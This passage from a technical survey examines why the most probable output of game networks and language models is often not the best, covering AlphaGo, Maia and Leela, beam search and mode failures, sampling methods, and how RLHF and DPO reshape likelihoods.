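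*AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) traces that figure to the policy network trained on human games. It is therefore the network's estimate for players like those in its training data, not a count of how often professionals play such moves. The true chance may have been higher. LeBrun and colleagues found that small language models give rare sentences too little probability, and a Go network could similarly underestimate rare moves.

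AlphaGo's search identified move 37 as good. Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move's average value must have been very high to overcome such a low prior. The low probability made the move harder to find and was not a reason to play it. If a few moves have most of the probability, a position with 250 legal moves can easily contain a hundred about as improbable as move 37, and most of them may be pointless.

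AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, an open-source Go program, would have made one other exchange of moves first and then played the same move. This is some evidence that the move was good, but KataGo also combines a policy, a value estimate and a search, so it and AlphaGo could share some errors.

Lee won the fourth game with move 78, which DeepMind gave the same odds of 1 in 10,000. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* reports that commentators praised the move and noted that AlphaGo made a mistake on the next one. The selection rule may help to explain the mistake. AlphaGo uses the same policy network to predict its opponent's replies, so its search would have spent few simulations on a reply with such a low prior.

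Both moves are famous because they worked. Improbable moves that lost games did not become famous, and neither did the far larger number that AlphaGo's search examined and rejected. The average quality of improbable moves depends on what share of them are good, which can't be inferred from one famous move.

### Predicting people and playing well

AlphaGo used predictions of human moves to help it win, whereas Maia, a family of chess networks, is designed only to predict them. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) trained nine versions of Maia, each on 12 million games from one band of player ratings on the chess site Lichess. They compared Maia with two much stronger programs: Stockfish, which at the time combined a fast search with evaluation rules written by experts, and Leela Chess Zero, which learns by playing against itself.

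| Program | Best share of human moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Maia | 52.9% |
| Leela | 46.0% |
| Stockfish | 41.1% |

When the researchers added a small tree search to Maia, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, even though search is essential to Leela's strength. A change that helps a program find strong moves can therefore make it worse at predicting likely ones.

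Maia and Leela nevertheless both predicted good human moves more accurately than bad ones, and they did worst on blunders. So likelihood and quality do go together in ordinary chess. This is partly because some positions are easy. When an opponent captures a piece, taking back is often the only good move, and nearly everyone sees it. All the models were more accurate in positions where the best move was far better than the second best. The result therefore mixes differences between positions with differences between moves in the same position, and only the second kind would help a player choose a move.

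The probability of a move also depends on whose moves the network predicts. The versions of Maia trained on players rated around 1100 and around 1900 chose the same move only 65% of the time. *Chessformer* (2026) introduces Maia's latest successor, Maia-3, which takes the players' ratings into account. *Matilda* (2026) calls Maia-3 the most accurate current predictor of human chess moves, and describes a similar KataGo network for Go that adjusts for a player's strength and the era of the game. The era matters for a case like move 37, because a move that was extremely unlikely in 2016 may be much more likely from players who have studied AlphaGo's games.

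### Moves that people call brilliant

Chess players mark an especially admired move with two exclamation points. Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, collected 8,574 games from popular study collections on Lichess, in which users had marked 820 moves this way. They trained a neural network to recognise those moves from the search results of Leela and of a version of Maia that plays at about the level of a good club player. Each engine searched every position five times, with search sizes ranging from 10 to 100,000 positions. The network scored 79% on a measure where guessing would score 50%.

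After a search of ten positions, the engines tended to give brilliant moves low chances of winning. Leela's estimates for these moves rose as the search grew and ended up higher than those for other moves. Maia's stayed much lower than Leela's even in the larger searches.

Zaidi and Guerzhoy then set Maia's estimate of the winning chances after each move to the lowest possible value and left Leela's estimates unchanged. The classifier's brilliance scores rose, which fits the idea that people admire strong moves that are hard to see, but the average rise was only 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers had also used that value as a filler wherever a search never reached the move, so the classifier may have been reacting partly to signs that the move was missing from the search.

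The experiment finds that, among moves Leela rates as equally strong, those that Maia undervalues are more likely to count as brilliant. This doesn't mean that moves Maia undervalues are usually strong. The experiment changed Maia's estimate of winning chances, not the probability it gives to a human playing the move.

### Forgotten puzzles in Leela

A low probability from AlphaGo's policy network or from Maia means that people seldom play the move. Leela learns from self-play rather than human games. A tree search chooses each move in self-play, and Leela's policy network learns to predict what share of the search's visits each move will receive. If Leela gives a good move too little probability, the cause is something it generalised from its own searches.

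Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found a systematic error of this kind in a 15-layer version of Leela. Each layer revises the network's internal representation of the board, and normally only the last layer's result is converted into move probabilities. To get move probabilities for every layer, the researchers switched off the contributions of the layers after it and passed what remained to the output stage. They used 10,000 chess puzzles, each with one clearly winning line.

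The network solved 88.6% of the puzzles without any search. In some of the others, a middle layer ranked the correct move first, but the final output ranked another move above it. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". Sacrifices, in which a player temporarily gives up material, appeared in 57% of the forgotten puzzles and 26% of the solved ones.

They looked more closely at 8,648 forgotten puzzles that are hard to solve without thinking ahead. They included a puzzle only if the network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier correct moves had been played. Almost half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. In 68.3% of them, the network chose a quiet move, one that neither captures a piece nor gives check.

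Leela also has a value head, a separate output that predicts the result of the game. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it rated the player's chance of winning higher after the correct move than after the move the policy chose. Likelihood and value thus disagreed within a single network. But the researchers had selected puzzles that the policy got wrong, so the 97.0% does not show how often the value head would be right when the two disagree in ordinary play. The figure also covers only two moves in each position, and picking the highest-value move among all the legal ones could give a lower success rate.

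In one forgotten checkmate, much of the small probability that the network gave the correct move came from looking ahead. This counts against a possible explanation, that the network had failed to look ahead and had found the move in its middle layers by luck. Earlier research had located a part of the network that carries information about a player's later moves back to the choice of the first one. When Sandmann and colleagues cut a single connection in that part, the probability of the correct move fell from 5.8% to 1.0%.

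They then measured how each layer's preferred moves affected features of the position such as the safety of the player's king. The late layers increasingly favoured safe moves over aggressive ones. To test whether this shift caused the errors, the researchers used steering: they adjusted the network's internal activity at a late layer so that it put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. The steered network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, which they had not used to tune the adjustment. On the original 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Adjustments in random directions helped much less.

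The researchers ran Leela's self-play search on the forgotten puzzles to check whether it undervalued sacrifices and so trained the network to do the same. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, so training on these positions would have taught the network the right answer. Such positions probably never came up in training. Most likely, the network learned a preference for safety that worked well in the games it played, and applied it to rare positions where it was wrong.

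That preference is still useful in most games. Playing without search, the network rated 1670 with moves read from its second-to-last layer and 2268 with moves from its final layer, even though much of the forgetting happens in the final layer. Puzzles are also an unusual sample, because people choose them for having a single winning move that is often surprising. The causal experiments cover only one version of Leela, and they don't explain exactly how the network represents safety.

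Leela normally plays with a search, and with enough of it the full engine solves the forgotten puzzles. As in the AlphaGo example, a low prior makes the correct move slower to find. On these puzzles, the search needs more simulations with priors from the final layer than with priors from the layer before it. On puzzles that the network already solves without search, it needs fewer simulations with the final layer's priors.

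## Why the most probable text is often poor

AlphaGo searches for moves that are likely to win, whereas the standard search method in text generation long sought only outputs that are likely under the model. Developers of translation systems, in particular, assumed that the most probable translation, called the mode, would usually be the best. There are too many possible translations to check, so they approximated the mode with beam search.

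Beam search builds several outputs at once, from left to right. At each step it extends every partial output with every possible next token, adds up the log-probabilities and keeps the K most probable results, where K is the beam size. With a beam size of one, it takes the most probable next token every time, which is called greedy decoding. In the earlier example with first tokens A and B, greedy decoding misses the mode, but a beam size of two finds it because it keeps both A and B.

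### Wider search, worse translations

Widening the beam in machine translation generally finds more probable translations, but they are often worse. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested different beam sizes on eight language pairs. In almost every case, quality fell once the beam grew past a certain size, which ranged from 4 (Czech to English) to about 30 (English to Romanian). Quality fell mainly because wider beams found shorter translations. Length normalisation usually moved the best size to between 30 and 50, but quality still dropped beyond it.

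Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the exact mode, which is the model's most probable translation of a sentence. Adding a token can only lower an output's probability, so once their search has one complete translation, it can discard every partial translation that is already less probable. They ran it on 2,169 English sentences with an English–German model and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

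| Search | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, containing only the token that ends the text. The same was true of almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. Beam search produced usable translations only because it usually failed to find the most probable one. Even with a beam size of 100, it missed the most probable translation for 53.6% of sentences.

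*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives an example of how an empty output can be the most probable one. The source text is a Chinese headline about a bombing that killed four people in Thailand. The translation model gives the empty output a log-probability of −7.91 and a good 12-token translation −9.60. The empty output is therefore about five times as likely as the good translation, though the model would produce it only about once in 2,700 samples.

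### Repetition in open-ended text

Stories are less constrained than translations, which have to match a source. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 continue the opening paragraphs of web pages for up to 200 tokens. They compared 5,000 passages from each decoding method with human-written text, and counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times.

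| Text | Perplexity | Repetitive passages |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam of 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Beam search produced text that was much more predictable than human writing, and much of it was repetitive. When prompted with a story about English-speaking unicorns, the model repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over with a beam width of 32. With a width of 64 or more, it stopped right after the prompt. Holtzman and colleagues found that, for nearly every phrase they tried, each repetition made another more probable, so a loop becomes harder to leave the longer it runs.

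Plain sampling, which draws each token in proportion to its probability, avoided loops but often produced nonsense. The vocabulary contains tens of thousands of improbable tokens, most of them unsuitable at any given point. If their combined probability is 1% at each step, a 200-token passage has about an 87% chance of including at least one. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, draws only from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, here 95%. The perplexity of its output was closest to that of human text.

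### The likelihood trap

These results suggest that text can be too probable as well as too improbable. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) chose 100 GPT-2 continuations that covered a wide range of likelihoods and had 146 crowdworkers rate them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell, a pattern the researchers call the likelihood trap.

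Every continuation was exactly 30 tokens long, so short outputs cannot explain the fall in quality, which began at a perplexity of about 7. For example, of three continuations of a sentence about a company's phone menu, one with a log-probability of −229 was a jumble of names and symbols, one at −86 made sense, and one at −23 repeated the prompt.

Under plain sampling, less than 0.5% of the model's outputs were above the turning point, so the trap matters mainly for methods that favor likely text.

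The curve mixes different prompts, and each point averages only five sentences. Likelihoods varied so much between prompts that a cutoff at −58 would remove almost none of the samples for some and nearly half for others, so it would not work as a general threshold. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless used it in a sampler that favoured likely whole sequences but rejected any above the cutoff. In a larger comparison with more than 38,000 paired ratings, the sampler did worse than every other method they tested.

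They also compared outputs that had the same likelihood but came from different methods. Raters clearly preferred text sampled at temperature 0.7 to plain samples, so quality can differ systematically between texts with equal likelihoods. This may be because a temperature of 0.7 favours likely tokens at every step, whereas a plain sample can reach the same likelihood with one bizarre word among many predictable ones. The experiment did not test this explanation.

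### Typical text and a biased coin

A biased coin helps explain why ordinary samples look so unlike the mode. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable sequence is all heads, with probability 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Each sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails has probability 0.6⁶⁰ × 0.4⁴⁰, or about 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰, roughly eleven million times smaller. But there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences, and together they have a total probability of about 8%. The number of heads falls between 50 and 70 about 97% of the time.

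When a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is tossed 100 times, the most probable sequence is all heads, which has a surprisal of 51.1 nats. A sequence with exactly 60 heads has a surprisal of 67.3 nats, which is also the entropy of the 100 tosses. Information theorists call a sequence typical if its surprisal is close to the entropy. As sequences get longer, nearly all of the probability belongs to typical ones, even though each is much less likely than all heads.

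The coin example explains why sampling almost never produces the mode, but it isn't evidence that the mode is bad. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) separates these two points and argues, on the second, that text which is as predictable as possible at every step carries almost no information.

The most probable sequence can be untypical, and how much that matters depends on the task. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, someone who has to guess each of 100 tosses should always guess heads, which gets 60 right on average, though a run of 100 heads would be very untypical. Guessing 60 heads and 40 tails in random positions gets only 52 right on average. Similarly, if each step in a text has one right answer, the most probable sequence may well be the best choice. A story has no single right word at each step, and readers would have little reason to read one if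 they could predict every word.

### The expected information hypothesis

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, turned the idea of typical text into a claim about human judgement. Their expected information hypothesis holds that people find text human-like when its surprisal is close to the average for natural language. If a model *q* approximates natural language well, human-like text *y* should usually satisfy

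|I(y) − H(q)| ≤ ε, where I(y) = −log q(y) and H(q) = Σ q(y) I(y)

I(y) is the text's surprisal and H(q) is the model's entropy, summed over all possible texts. The hypothesis does not fix the margin ε. In their tests, the researchers set it to one standard deviation of the surprisal of the model's own samples. For the coin, that would cover 56 to 64 heads. They argue for the hypothesis on the grounds that people use language to pass on information efficiently, and that text with too much information is hard to process while text with too little is dull.

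The researchers tested the hypothesis with GPT-2 trained to write stories and BART trained to summarise news. Each model produced text by several methods, from beam search to plain sampling. Annotators rated more than 3,000 examples, including texts written by people, on scales from 0 to 7. The researchers estimated the model's entropy for each prompt by drawing 100 samples from it.

The surprisal of the human texts and the best-rated machine texts clustered around the entropy, while the worst-rated machine texts tended to have much lower surprisal. Texts inside the margin had significantly higher average ratings than texts outside it. The researchers ranked outputs for the same prompt against each other, so part of this evidence is within-prompt, unlike Zhang and colleagues' curve.

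The tests mostly compared typical text with text that was too probable. Fewer than 5% of the rated texts were on the improbable side of the margin, because most of the methods favour likely tokens. Meister and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical theory of typical sequences does not strictly apply to language models, so the evidence for the hypothesis is the ratings rather than a theorem.

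Surprisal near the entropy is not enough to make text good. The average surprisal of plain samples equals the model's entropy by definition, yet Zhang and colleagues' raters preferred samples from methods that favour likely tokens. Holtzman and colleagues' perplexities also suggest this. They correspond to an average surprisal of 3.12 per token for plain samples and 2.52 for human text, so the human text was more predictable than GPT-2's typical output. One explanation is that GPT-2 did not approximate human writing well enough for the hypothesis to apply.

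Typical sampling, a method based on the same idea, keeps the tokens whose surprisal is closest to the entropy of the next-token distribution. *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (2024) found that it was among the three least effective methods on seven datasets.

The hypothesis is also about human-like text, and Meister and colleagues treat being human-like as necessary but not sufficient for quality. For example, an ordinary-looking program that computes variance with the textbook formula could have exactly the expected surprisal and still fail on large readings. The hypothesis also doesn't imply that an unusually good solution has to look typical.

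### Competing explanations

Researchers disagree about why the mode is so often bad. One possible cause is that short outputs tend to have higher total probability. Stahlberg and Byrne tested this on the 48% of their sentences for which a slower, length-controlled search was practical. The exact mode scored 27.2 BLEU, while beam search with a beam of 10 scored 37.0. When they allowed only translations as long as the human one, the most probable translation scored 37.9. Length therefore explains most of the mode's poor quality in translation, but it cannot explain the likelihood trap, which appeared among texts of equal length.

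Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, attribute the problem to the practice of searching for the most probable output. They drew 1,000 samples for each sentence from translation models. For English to German, in the part of the data most like the training text, all 1,000 samples were different for 37% of sentences. Empty translations were rare, and where one appeared, it came up about once in the 1,000 samples. When probability is spread over so many outputs, the most probable one is a poor guide to what the model has learned.

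One alternative to searching for the most probable text is to draw several samples and choose the one most similar to the rest, a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding. An empty translation resembles none of the others, so it isn't chosen. With 30 samples, the method roughly matched beam search overall and did better when training data was scarce. In effect, it looks for a probable group of similar outputs instead of a single probable string, much as one might add up the probabilities of all the wordings of one strategy.

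The mode being unrepresentative does not explain why it is so often empty or repetitive, since an unrepresentative output could just as easily be good. Yoshida and colleagues offer an explanation that applies even to a perfect model. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts for a scientific paper, and a small share of the training examples contain one of ten faulty texts instead. The probability of a good abstract is spread over about 10³⁰ texts, but the probability of a faulty one is spread over only ten, so a faulty text becomes the mode once the error rate passes about 8 in 10³⁰. At an error rate of one in a trillion, an exact search for the most probable text would always return a faulty abstract, even though a user sampling from the model would almost never see one.

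An exact copy of the input can be more probable than any single good translation, because there is only one such copy and the many good translations divide probability among themselves. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) found that wider beams produced more output in the wrong language, and that some of it nearly copied the source sentence.

Yoshida and colleagues also computed exact modes for three models with 7 billion parameters. The mode was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts with the base model LLaMA, compared with 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA further trained on full responses to users. LLaMA's non-empty modes were mostly answers to factual questions that have only one answer. This fits their explanation, because the probability is not split among many good answers to such questions.

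They then steered beam search away from outputs that a reward model scored poorly. Human raters preferred the steered outputs in 55% of comparisons and the ordinary ones in 30.5%. High likelihood may therefore be a reasonable guide to quality once something else has ruled out the bad outputs, although here some of the information about quality came from the reward model.

Besides faulty training data, errors in the probabilities a model learns can make its most probable text poor. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied nine models that write out long reasoning before they answer. At low temperature, all of them sometimes got stuck repeating themselves on problems from a mathematics contest. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, but QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it had learned from, looped in only 4%. If the smaller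 model had learned the larger one's probabilities exactly, it would not loop more often, so the difference must come from errors in learning.

Pipis and colleagues describe how such an error can arise. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. If the student cannot tell which of five steps is correct, training leads it to split the 70% equally, giving each step 14%. Restating the fact, still at 30%, becomes the student's most probable action, and greedy decoding may choose it repeatedly. Higher temperatures mostly stopped the loops, but the student's responses were still longer than the teacher's.

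These explanations are compatible, and each accounts for some failures better than others. Length explains most of the short translations, rare faults in the data can explain why empty outputs and copies are the most probable, and learning errors explain why a student model loops more than its teacher. All of these explanations except simple learning errors predict fewer failures when there are few good answers. *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) cites one such case, in which the model only has to produce the correct inflected form of a word and the mode seems to be adequate.

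### Evidence from newer models

Most of the classic results come from GPT-2 and from translation systems that are tiny by current standards. Later work suggests that the best decoding method still depends on the type of task. On the base version of Llama 2, *A Thorough Examination* found that methods such as greedy decoding and beam search generally did better than sampling on code, mathematics, summarisation and translation, but worse on open-ended text. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) reports that beam search with a beam of 5 consistently gave better translations than sampling.

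These beams are narrow, and wider ones can still make outputs worse. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) tested Cohere's Command R on requests to answer in a different language from the prompt. For languages outside the Indo-European family, the share of answers in the right language fell from 73.9% with greedy decoding to 65.6% with a beam of 10. In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) found that the best beam size varied widely between target languages, but they tried no beam wider than 7 because earlier studies had found very wide beams ineffective.

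Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking the Likelihood Trap* that language models still frequently produce repetitive open-ended text with a dull vocabulary. On tasks with right answers, Zenn and Geiping changed the settings of eight decoding methods on recent Qwen and Olmo models. The changes almost always made the outputs more probable, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. They used beam widths of at most three, so the experiment does not test wide search. None of these studies repeats Zhang and colleagues' ratings, or the exact search for the mode, on a frontier model.

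Developers can also train a model so that its likelihoods follow quality more closely. *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (Wu, Lei and Monz, 2025) used 16 translations of each of about 2,000 English sentences, scored with an automatic quality measure. The researchers trained translation models to increase the correlation between likelihood and score across the translations of each sentence. With a beam size of 5, the retrained models translated better than the standard versions, and their likelihoods matched expert ratings more closely than some systems built to estimate translation quality.

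## How preference training changes the relation

Wu, Lei and Monz trained translation models to make likelihood follow quality. Developers give most chatbots further training for a different purpose, to produce responses that people prefer, and this also changes the likelihoods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes responses, a reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of those with high scores. A model trained only for high scores would drift towards texts that the reward model overrates, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier probabilities.

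### Base probability tilted by reward

For a prompt *x*, the objective is to maximise

Σ q(y | x) r(x, y) − β Σ q(y | x) log [q(y | x) / p(y | x)]

where the sums run over all possible responses, p is the model before preference training, q is the trained model and r is the reward. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, and the constant β sets how heavily it counts. In practice p is often a base model that developers have already trained on example responses, but "base likelihood" here means the likelihood under p in either case.

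To find the best q, define a new distribution

p⁺(y | x) = p(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r and substituting it into the objective leaves β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence of q from p⁺. The first term doesn't depend on q, and the divergence is never below zero, so the best possible q is p⁺ itself. Ideal preference training multiplies each response's base probability by the exponential of its reward divided by β, and then rescales.

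In the variance example, before preference training, the model uses the textbook formula in 98% of its answers and Welford's method in 2%. Suppose a reward model scores every version of Welford's method 2 points higher than the textbook formula. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of Welford's method by e², about 7.4, and its share rises to 13%. With β = 0.5, the factor is about 55 and the share rises to 53%. If the reward model doesn't detect the rounding problem and scores both methods equally, the shares don't change. Preference training can make a rare good answer common, but only if the answer gets a higher reward than the alternatives, and rarer answers need a larger difference in reward.

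### From the formula to a trade-off

Taking logarithms, and leaving out the prompt for brevity, gives

log q(y) = log p(y) + r(y) / β − log Z

Tan and colleagues combine this with the fact behind the coin example, that the average surprisal of a large sample is close to the entropy. For many texts sampled from the trained model, the average of log q is therefore close to −H(q). Averaging each term over the sample and moving log Z to the other side gives

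average log p + average r / β ≈ log Z − H(q)

The right-hand side is the same for every large sample, so a sample with a higher average reward than another must have a lower average log-probability under the base model.

Suppose β is 2, the trained model's entropy is 100 and log Z is 5, so the right-hand side is −95. A sample with an average reward of 20 then has an average base log-probability of −105, and one with an average reward of 24 has −107. The approximation is good for samples of realistic size. If the surprisal of single texts has a standard deviation of 30, the average over 2,000 texts has at most a 1.8% chance of being off by 5 or more.

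However, the result constrains only the sum. In a large sample drawn in the ordinary way, average reward and average base likelihood each also settle near a fixed value, so two such samples will hardly differ in either. A sizeable trade-off requires a change in the mix of texts, and the obvious way to change it is through the sampling method. Tan and colleagues derive the effect for a simplified sampler that drops the same tokens from both models. Temperature is a harder case because raising it weakens the influence of both the reward and the base model, so the formula alone does not imply that reward should then go up.

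### The trade-off in experiments

For a synthetic test, Tan and colleagues drew a random distribution over 1,000 made-up strings to serve as the trained model, distorted it to get a base model, and defined the reward as the logarithm of the ratio between the two. They then built 1,000 collections of 100,000 samples each, spread evenly over ten bands of average base likelihood. Among the collections whose average surprisal was close to the trained model's entropy, average reward and average base log-probability had a correlation of −0.92. This correlation follows almost directly from their definition of the reward. The collections with surprisal close to the entropy were typically about 10⁸⁴ times as probable as the others, which confirmed that they are the ones to expect in practice.

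The test on real models used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with RLHF to be helpful, along with the base model and reward model from its training. The researchers sampled two responses to each of 1,000 prompts under 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature, which gave 50,000 scored responses. They then resampled the 2,000 responses from each combination many times, averaging the reward and base log-probability each time. The correlation between these two averages was −0.93.

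As temperature rose from 0.5 to 1.5, base likelihood fell and reward rose. At temperature 1, methods that cut off unlikely tokens produced text with higher base likelihood and lower reward than plain sampling. However, the reported average reward was lower for nucleus sampling that kept 95% of the probability than for nucleus sampling that kept 90%, which does not fit this pattern because keeping 95% cuts off less.

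The correlation of −0.93 is less conclusive than it sounds because all the averages come from 25 sets of responses, so it mostly describes differences between sampling settings on one model. The researchers also used total log-probabilities without correcting for length. If higher temperatures produced longer responses and the reward model scored longer responses higher, part of the trade-off would be due to length.

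Single responses showed the opposite pattern. Pooled over all 25 settings, the responses with higher base likelihood tended to have higher rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.38 (it was 0.43 in the synthetic test). Statisticians call this kind of reversal between individuals and group averages Simpson's paradox. Four invented responses are enough to produce it:

| Temperature | Base log-probability | Reward |
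|---|---|---|
| Low | −40 | 4 |
| Low | −140 | 0 |
| High | −50 | 5 |
| High | −150 | 1 |

At either temperature, the likelier response has the higher reward. But raising the temperature lowers the average log-probability from −90 to −100 and increases the average reward from 2 to 3.

Neither correlation helps much in choosing among answers to one question, because the positive one comes mostly from comparing outputs across prompts and the negative one from comparing whole collections of text.

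### One answer, two likelihoods

After preference training, the base model's likelihoods and the trained model's can rank the same answers in opposite orders, as in this invented case with β = 0.5:

| | Base log-probability | Reward | Reward / β | Trained log-probability, before subtracting log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common answer | −40 | 1 | 2 | −38 |
| Unusual answer | −46 | 5 | 10 | −36 |

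The common answer is about 400 times as likely as the unusual one under the base model, but the unusual answer is about seven times as likely as the common one under the trained model. Log Z is the same for both answers, so subtracting it would not change their order.

The trained model's likelihood still includes the base model's likelihood, so even after ideal training it does not rank answers purely by reward. With a larger β, the common answer would have remained more likely. Subtracting the base log-probability from the trained one leaves reward / β minus log Z, which ranks answers to the same prompt by reward. It does not rank answers across prompts, because Z varies from prompt to prompt.

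Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF, trains on that difference and needs no separate reward model. Its data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a rater has preferred *w* to *l*. The loss on a pair is

−log σ(β log [q(w) / p(w)] − β log [q(l) / p(l)]), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Tan and colleagues repeated their experiment on a model trained this way and found a correlation of −0.97. They had no reward model for it, so they computed the reward from the two models' probabilities. This makes the result weaker evidence about quality as people judge it.

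### How often the preferred answer is the likelier one

Preference-trained models often give the rejected response in a pair a higher likelihood than the preferred one, even though the training is meant to favor the preferred one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher likelihood. This compares responses to the same prompt, with human or AI preference as the measure of quality. Most of the trained models tested scored below 60% on common preference datasets, where guessing would score 50%.

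Perfect training would not always reach 100% either. Let *f* be the share of raters who prefer *w*. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of such choices, the difference in reward between the two responses is log [f / (1 − f)]. Substituting this into the tilted distribution gives

q(w) / q(l) = [p(w) / p(l)] × [f / (1 − f)]^(1/β)

If 80% of raters prefer *w* and β is 0.1, ideal training multiplies the ratio of *w*'s probability to *l*'s by 4¹⁰, or about a million. After training, *w* is more likely than *l* unless the base model made *l* more than about a million times as likely as *w*, a gap of about 14 in log-probability. Two long responses can easily differ by more than that.

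Chen and colleagues used this formula to calculate the accuracy that perfect training would reach. For a dataset of responses to everyday instructions, they compared this ideal accuracy with the accuracy of four real models. The ideal figures are medians over a range of β values.

| Model | Total likelihood: actual | Total likelihood: ideal | Per-token likelihood: actual | Per-token likelihood: ideal |
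|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

All four models did worse than chance at picking the response raters preferred when scored by total likelihood. Length probably explains much of this, because raters tend to prefer longer responses, which have lower total likelihoods. But per-token scores, which adjust for length, were barely better than chance.

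To see why, the researchers trained three models with DPO on pairs of chat responses. In a run with the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia, when the loss on held-out data was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the starting model had ranked wrongly. The loss falls whenever *w* gains on *l* relative to the starting model, even if *l* remains ahead. It begins at 0.69 for every pair. With β = 0.1, a pair in which *l* starts 10 ahead in log-probability changes order only when its loss drops below 0.31. If *l* starts 50 ahead, the threshold is 0.007.

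A model can also get better at ranking while its writing gets worse. Chen and colleagues tracked the win rate, or how often GPT-4 preferred the model's responses to those of a baseline. Early in training, the win rate and ranking accuracy rose together. As the model moved further from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. They do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality, and they suggest that pushing apart the likelihoods of preferred and rejected responses eventually damages the writing ability acquired in pretraining.

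These four models are small and date from 2023 and early 2024, so newer ones may rank better. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, trace the problem to the starting model's role in the DPO loss. If the starting model strongly favours the wrong response, a modest improvement makes the loss small, and training mostly stops correcting the pair while its order is still wrong. If the starting model already favours the right response, training may keep adjusting the pair unnecessarily. Their method sets a target for each pair, large when the order is wrong and zero when it is right. They report better ranking accuracy and better responses than with earlier methods.

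*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) extends the test to sets of five responses, checking whether their order by per-token likelihood matches their order by preference. Researchers are still designing training methods to make the two orders match, which suggests that ordinary preference training does not reliably do so.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

The trade-off treats reward and base likelihood as separate quantities, but the reward can itself favour common text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have met before and to judge text that is easy to process as more truthful. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the resulting preference for conventional text typicality bias. They model it as

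r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log p(y | x) + noise

where r_true is the response's real usefulness and α is the weight that raters give to typicality.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the difference in per-token log-probability predicted which response was rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with the base version of GLM 4.5. A response's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when the log-probability difference in its favor was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below. The effect was similar when they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness.

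They also tested five base models on four other preference datasets. The preferred response was the more likely one in 54% to 62% of pairs, and this percentage tended to be higher for larger models. GPT-4 made the judgements in one of the datasets, so the results don't reflect only human preferences.

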